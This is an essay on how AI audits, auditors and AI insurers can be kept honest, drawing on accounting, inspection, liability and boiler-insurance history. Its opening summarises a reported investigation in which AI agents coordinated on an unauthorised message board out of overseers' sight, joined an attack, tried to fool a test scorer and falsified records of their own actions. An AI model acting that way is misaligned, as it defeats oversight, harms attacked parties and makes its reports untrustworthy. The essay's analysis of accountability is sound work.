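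METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined an attack. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly, and they were looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the records of what they did.

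| | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| People and time | Three investigators, six days at OpenAI over three visits |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, as defined by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI, one of them added at its request |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board's contents and conversations with nine researchers, but no access to the main model involved |
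| Funding | No fee, but about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Review | OpenAI could remove private information, but not a general description of the scope and terms |

OpenAI gave the investigators more access than the original agreement required. It had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back twice when they raised questions about the data. They had about 285 transcripts during the first two visits and received most of the rest on the third. METR estimates that the final set covered over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

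The limits still kept the investigators from examining much of what an outsider would want to know, including whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its own inquiry was adequate, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's own report, published the same day, covered events before and after the attack. METR had not seen or checked that report. Someone who heard that independent researchers had investigated the incident could easily think they had confirmed OpenAI's whole account.

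The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been responsible for about 5% of the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The investigators spent the free credits on the work and could not keep them as payment, but the credits were worth about as much as the estimated cost of an entire audit at the first AI Assurance Level. OpenAI also commented on more than confidential details, and METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR wrote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in the future had affected decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

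A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI could remove material and refuse access next time. Another reader said it was much better than having only the company's version. Both are partly right. The report contains damaging detail that a company's publicity department would be very unlikely to release, so it deserves some trust on the questions it covers. But it is a weak test of whether OpenAI would let new damaging information be published, because the company had already disclosed the break-in and described the message board at a conference on 5 August.

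OpenAI's announcement in July may have mattered as much as the contract. Once the public knew that an investigation was under way and a report would follow, silence would, by Grossman and Milgrom's argument, have suggested bad results. A developer that commissions a routine audit in private doesn't face that pressure to publish.

### What can reasonably stay secret

Some test results include details that would help criminals. SecureBio can tell the public that a model found a way around DNA screening, but a full description might help someone use it. Publishing an attack on a popular model is dangerous until the developer has fixed the weakness. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and test questions lose much of their value if models can learn the answers in training.

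Forcing developers to publish everything could also lead them to test less. In a note summarised in PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR acknowledged that disclosure rules might encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. It suggested sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

A developer can usually keep an attack secret while revealing who tested the model, which version they tested, what claim they examined and whether they found a serious problem. These facts would help readers judge the model and would be of little use to an attacker.

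### Making silence informative

Registering tests in advance would address audit shopping most directly. Before an audit began, the auditor would record its subject, its method and the date the result was due. The entry could stay sealed until the model's launch if the developer's plans were confidential.

Suppose a developer registers two audits, each with a 60% chance of catching a flaw, and publishes one clean report. Suppose also that 10% of reports go missing for innocent reasons. If the system is sound, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of the two reports is missing. If the system is flawed and the developer hides bad results, the chance is 46%. A reader who began with a 20% estimate that the system is flawed should therefore raise it to 39%. Without the register, the reader would see only the clean report and lower the estimate to 9%.

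A register would also need to cover tests that end early. If METR had to state how many companies began its study and how many finished, readers would at least know whether any had dropped out. But there are so few developers that readers might guess which company had left, and some companies might refuse to join for that reason.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside organisations run the benchmarks for each new model, using standard methods, and commit to publishing the results at launch. This would stop a developer from withdrawing a bad score. But the developer would still choose the tests, so it could leave out the ones it expects to fail. A fixed minimum list of tests would prevent this, and developers could add others.

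A fixed publication deadline can allow time to repair flaws. The auditor could announce immediately that it had finished the audit, then publish the details after 90 days unless a regulator agreed to a longer delay. If the developer alone could extend the deadline, a flaw that was expensive to fix might stay secret indefinitely. Some weaknesses in AI models have no complete fix, and for those the auditor could publish the verdict and keep the method private.

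A regulator could also receive the full report and check that the public version was fair. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) notes that several developers already give national AI safety institutes details of their tests. Anthropic gave an outside reviewer, METR (2026), an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. A regulator would need the expertise to understand such reports and the power to object to redactions. Otherwise the full version might go unread while the public relied on the developer's summary.

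Developers could take a simpler step without waiting for a register or a regulator. Each published audit could include a signed list of every other outside test of the same version, including any that ended early. A developer could still lie, but it would have to make a false statement rather than keep quiet. The list would be worth little unless confidentiality agreements let auditors speak up when a developer left them off.

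## Can reputation, inspection, liability or insurance keep auditors careful?

A list of outside tests shows which audits took place, but not whether the auditors did them properly. Auditors are more likely to work carefully if they face consequences for bad work. A careless auditor may lose customers, fail a government inspection or face a lawsuit. If it also insures its clients, it may have to pay for losses from problems it missed.

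### Reputation and the fall of Arthur Andersen

DeAngelo expected big auditors to be honest because they could lose all their other clients if one cover-up were exposed. Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms, is an obvious test of this. It audited Enron, an energy company that hid debts and inflated its profits before going bankrupt in December 2001. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. By DeAngelo's reasoning, Andersen should have been willing to lose Enron to protect the rest of its business.

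But the partner in charge of a large account has different interests from the firm. Suppose a partner earns $1 million a year, $800,000 of it from one client, and would lose the whole $1 million in a scandal. Reporting the client's fraud would lose the partner $800,000, so the partner is better off financially keeping quiet unless the chance of discovery is above 80%. If the firm gets 1% of its revenue from that client and would lose all its revenue in a scandal, it is better off keeping quiet only if the chance is below 1%. A firm can reduce this conflict by letting specialists outside the account settle disputed questions. Andersen had such specialists, but it took one of them, Carl Bass, off Enron matters after Enron complained.

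Andersen's staff then shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Many clients left before the verdict, as DeAngelo's theory predicts. But the criminal case also threatened Andersen's right to audit public companies, so clients had reason to leave even if they still trusted its work. The evidence from share prices is also unclear. Chaney and Philipich found in 2002 that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell after it admitted the shredding, which suggests that investors had lost confidence in its audits. Nelson, Price and Rountree argued in 2008 that other market news could explain the fall.

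Andersen's collapse shows how quickly an auditor can lose its business. It is poor evidence that fear of such a loss keeps auditors careful, because Andersen was not careful even though it had as much to lose as any of its rivals.

It also left only four very large firms, which weakened the threat to the survivors. A multinational company that wants to punish one of them has at most three alternatives, some of which may have conflicts of interest. Prosecutors also have to consider what would happen if another firm collapsed. In 2005, KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters and paid $456 million, but avoided a trial. The same reluctance may protect the few organisations that can test advanced AI.

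Reputation keeps auditors careful only if customers learn about bad audits and care about them. Auditors of hacked blockchain protocols lost market share for a few months at most, and some clients of the accounting firm BF Borgers stayed after inspectors had criticised its work. An AI auditor's failures may not even become visible, because its record will still look perfect if it misses a dangerous ability that nobody happens to misuse.

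### How the US regulator inspects auditors

Enron's collapse also led Congress to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit public companies. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the PCAOB must inspect firms with 100 or more public company clients every year, and the others at least once every three years.

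Inspectors pick some of a firm's finished audits, mostly ones that look risky, and examine the work on important items such as revenue. The main type of finding is a "Part I.A deficiency", which means the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still be right, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte.

The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to object before the board publishes the final version. By law, the board must keep secret the part that criticizes the firm's quality control unless the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months, according to the PCAOB's report on KPMG (2026). This gives firms a good reason to fix problems, but a company choosing an auditor can't see which firms had them.

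The best evidence that inspections work comes from foreign auditors. Those that audit companies listed in the United States are subject to PCAOB inspection, but some governments, including China's, long refused to let the inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. Those open to inspection gave more warnings that clients might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began, which makes it less likely that something else caused the differences.

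DeFond and Lennox (2017) studied American audits of internal controls. After inspectors criticised an audit firm's work, the firm reported more control weaknesses, mainly at clients whose accounts contained errors. This suggests that auditors were not issuing more warnings just to protect themselves.

Inspections work best when auditors don't know which files the inspectors will open. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its employees then reviewed and improved the files for some of those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams.

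### Are the latest results too good?

The six largest audit firms' deficiency rates have fallen sharply, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | Deficient audits, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
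| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse in inspections. In 2024, inspectors found problems in 39% of all the audits they examined, and in about half of the ones done by eight mid-sized firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so these rates don't describe the firms' work as a whole.

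The four biggest firms' combined rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog article that this is hard to believe. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. Kramer puts the odds that chance alone caused the drop at 1 in 14,000. Something must have changed, but it could have been the audits, how inspectors picked them, or the regulator's willingness to criticise.

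In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, forced out the PCAOB's chair that July, later replaced all but one of its board members, and cut its budget and staff. Disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and penalties fell by half (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, who used to work for EY, plans to change the inspection programme (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026). Two months after Cohn's report, the board was preparing to close its investor advocate's office.

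Kramer also noticed that the board dated two of the four latest reports 21 May 2026 but the others 12 June and 22 July. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the improvement. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports that the acting chair predicted further improvement in 2025, before the new board took office. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but outsiders can't tell how much.

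A reader who wants to know whether auditors are doing their job therefore also has to check whether the inspectors are doing theirs. The PCAOB could make this easier by publishing how many findings it dropped between the draft and final reports, without naming the clients.

### An inspector for AI auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and his co-authors put "credible oversight of auditors" first among five conditions for their plan to work. They want auditors to disclose financial ties to the companies they audit, and they want a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A body like the PCAOB could enforce such rules and examine finished audits.

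An overseer of AI auditors would have far fewer audits to examine than the PCAOB, which looked at 64 by each of the four biggest accounting firms in 2025. An AI auditor might do only two a year. If one in five of its audits were deficient, there would be a 64% chance that neither of those two was. The overseer would learn more by examining every audit of the largest developers, which is feasible when there are so few.

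As with back-checks, inspectors would need the version of the model that the auditor tested. Without it, they could read the auditor's notes but not repeat the tests.

### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a different arrangement in 2023. Under their "regulatory markets", the government would set the goals for AI safety and license private regulators to compete over how to meet them. The Foundation for American Innovation, which describes the proposal in an essay supporting a bill based on a similar idea, expects each licensed firm to build a track record. The hope is that firms will compete to find better tests, while the threat of losing a licence stops them from competing to be lenient.

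The July 2026 text of a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the largest AI developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". It would apply to companies that over three years have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The verifier would judge whether a developer does enough to keep the expected benefits of its models greater than their catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

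Several rules in the bill address problems that earlier audit markets have had:

| Problem | What the bill would require |
|---|---|
| The auditor sees too little | The developer must provide unredacted records, staff and systems, and the report must describe any serious limits on access |
| The developer buries the report | The verifier sends it to the government and the developer at the same moment, and the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days |
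| The report goes out of date | The verifier reports at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds |
| Nobody checks the auditor | The government can order a new assessment to reproduce the findings, much like a back-check in Gujarat |

The developer would still choose its verifier, so a verifier that wants to keep the developer's business would have a reason to be lenient. But the government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the standard. The verifier can keep its licence if it shows that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

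That exception rewards honest warnings, but also excessive ones. A verifier that recommends 200 changes is more likely to have mentioned the one that turns out to matter, and the developer may struggle to tell which are urgent. Officials could discourage this by also checking for false alarms.

Revoking a licence also requires the government to know that a model fell short of the standard, which compares benefits with risks. Experts could disagree about both. If there were only three licensed verifiers, officials might hesitate to shut one down, as prosecutors have reason to hesitate before charging a big accounting firm. The bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on how many verifiers there are and how independent they are.

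Fathom, a group that helped develop the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill. AVERI welcomed the bill's auditing rules but wants further changes. NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the audits in an earlier draft could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The bill is not yet law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Democratic and Republican co-sponsors, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one co-sponsor wanted the main committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing models. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow.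 The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress in early January 2027.

Passing the bill could also remove some protection. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the July version would stop states from imposing their own audit rules for catastrophic AI risks, and names the Illinois law as a target. To avoid losing protection, the federal rules would need to work at least as well as the state audits they displaced.

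### Who can sue an auditor?

A client can sue its auditor for breaking their contract, but others who relied on the report have a weaker claim. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a company had lent money relying on audited accounts that turned out to be badly wrong. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that the lender could sue the accountants for fraud but not for ordinary negligence, because otherwise one careless mistake could expose them to unlimited claims from strangers.

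Many American courts have since allowed claims by readers who the auditor knew would rely on the report. Investors who buy newly issued shares can also sue the auditor under securities law without proving fraud. A hospital that bought a chatbot after finding an audit summary online would probably have neither kind of claim. Courts are more willing to hear cases about physical injury, but a patient harmed by the chatbot would still have to prove that a careful audit would have prevented the injury.

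Evidence that liability improves audits is mixed. When British firms changed their legal form to protect their partners' personal wealth, Lennox and Li (2012) found no sign that their audits got worse. In China, Firth, Mo and Wong (2012) found that auditors with unlimited liability were more willing to express reservations about a client's accounts than auditors with limited liability. The British firms could still lose their business in a lawsuit, so the change may have made less difference to them.

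Auditors can limit their liability by contract. The smart-contract audit platform Sherlock says in its documentation that it can't guarantee to find any particular flaw, and it disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows. The warning is reasonable, because no tester can honestly promise to find everything. But careless auditors can use the same disclaimer, and if it holds up in court, it protects them as much as it protects careful ones.

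The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers much more. In the July text, nobody could sue them over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model they had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. Claimants would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. If a verifier deliberately ignored a dangerous flaw and the model then carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property but injured nobody, the owners could not recover anything from the verifier.

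Fathom praises the bill for creating a market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Verifiers could lose their licences, but that may not be enough to keep them careful. Suppose a licence brings in $3 million profit a year, worth about $30 million at 10% interest, and a verifier could save $1 million a year by doing less work. If that raised its yearly chance of losing the licence by two percentage points, the expected cost would be $600,000 a year, less than the saving. Doing less work would become unprofitable only if the chance rose by more than about 3.3 percentage points.

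Without immunity, a small non-profit evaluator might refuse to assess dangerous models, because one lawsuit could bankrupt it. Even under unlimited liability, a firm with $20 million couldn't pay a $2 billion claim. Congress could instead make verifiers liable for gross negligence up to a fixed amount and require them to insure against that liability. Victims would still recover only part of a very large loss, but verifiers would have more to lose than their licence.

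### Boiler inspectors who paid for explosions

An insurer has a more direct reason to inspect well, because it pays when something goes wrong. Suppose a boiler has a 1% chance of exploding each year and an explosion would lead to a $50,000 claim. The insurer expects to pay $500 a year in claims. A $100 inspection that halves the risk cuts that to $250, but a careless one that finds nothing only adds $100 to the insurer's costs. An inspector on a flat fee of $100 would earn the same for either inspection.

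The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut in 1866, a year after boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed more than a thousand people. The company sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured and spent a large part of its income on those inspections. Owners who wanted cover had to make repairs.

It is hard to say how many explosions this prevented, because insured boilers might have been safer even without the inspections. Careful owners were probably more likely to buy insurance, and the company could turn down dangerous boilers. Insurance also didn't cover boilers whose owners didn't want it. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state adopted detailed boiler rules soon after. Many states now require inspections but accept those by insurers' qualified inspectors. This way,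 the law reaches owners who would not have bought insurance, and insurers still have their own money at stake.

### When Sherlock paid for a missed flaw

Sherlock tried something similar with smart contracts by offering to cover some losses from code it had audited. In March 2023 a thief took almost $200 million from Euler, a lending protocol, through a flaw in a function Euler had added the previous year. Sherlock acknowledged that its review had missed the flaw and approved a $4.5 million claim within days. The thief later returned nearly all the recoverable money.

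Sherlock was one of several firms that had audited parts of Euler, and it had agreed in advance to pay if its own work failed, a much stronger commitment than a disclaimer. But the claim came to only about 2% of the theft, so the payment gave Sherlock far less reason to prevent the loss than Euler's customers had. The money also came from outside investors, not from the people who had read the code. Such a payout affects how carefully reviewers work only if the auditor cares about keeping its investors or shares the losses with its reviewers.

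Sherlock now describes its cover, Sherlock Shield, as optional and "not insurance". The cover has exclusions, and Sherlock warns in its documentation that "the existence of a stated limit does not guarantee funds will be available". A customer who sees that a project has Sherlock cover should therefore find out how much money is set aside, what it covers, and whether other projects could claim that money first.

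### Insurance for AI agents

AIUC, which certifies AI agents, combines a standard, testing and insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers subjects including security, safety, reliability and data protection. A business whose agent meets the standard can use the test results to help get insurance against losses the agent causes, for example by leaking customers' data or making a false promise to a buyer.

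An agent can change after it passes. If its developer updates it every month and each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw is 14% after three months and 46% after a year. AIUC's quarterly tests therefore give the insurer a chance to notice new flaws before many build up.

The joint service with the accountants' institute, the AICPA, adds a SOC 2 examination of the company's controls to the tests of the agent. Together they cover more than either does alone, because each might miss problems the other finds. For example, a tester might discover that the agent can be tricked into refunding strangers, and an accountant might discover that nobody reads the complaints about it.

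Whether this arrangement makes anyone more careful depends on who pays the claims. If AIUC writes the standard and earns a commission on each policy while another insurer covers the losses, AIUC has a reason to sell as many policies as possible, and it is the insurer that has a reason to insist on good tests. AIUC's incentives would be closer to Hartford's if it paid part of every claim, or if its commission fell when claims rose.

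Insurers have few AI claims to learn from so far. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, and that licensed verifiers could supply one. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes such verifiers. If Freedman and Hadfield are right, insurers can't yet replace good auditors, because they need auditors' reports to set premiums.

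### Losses that insurers can't handle

Insurers rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI agent. If the losses are independent, it will usually pay about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all the companies use the same model and a single flaw affects them together, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. At $12 million a year in premiums, it would need more than 80 years to save that much.

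A boiler explosion in Boston didn't make one in Hartford more likely, but an attack that works on one company's AI agent may work on others, because thousands of companies may rely on the same few models. To limit its losses from one such attack, an insurer can cap how many users of each model it covers, but many companies may not know which models their suppliers use.

Insurers also limit how much they will pay for one event, which weakens their reason to prevent the worst ones. Suppose a $100,000 inspection would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. The inspection would save society $500,000 a year on average. But if the policy pays at most $50 million, the inspection would save the insurer only $25,000 a year, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it.

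Nuclear power has the same problem. A US law passed in 1957 and since amended requires owners of nuclear plants to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any of their plants costs more than that insurance covers. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. AI developers could share costs in the same way, but so few companies could not cover the largest losses even together, and no payment could make up for many deaths.

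Competition can weaken insurers' standards too. A company that only wants a certificate to show customers may choose the insurer that asks the fewest questions. If a disaster happens about once in 20 years, an insurer that skips inspections has a 60% chance of going ten years without one. During that time it can charge less than a careful rival and still look more profitable. Its managers may have collected their bonuses and left by the time the claims arrive.

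Regulators could set a minimum level of inspection and require insurers to hold enough money for a bad year. They would then have to check that insurers followed those rules, much as the PCAOB does with auditors.
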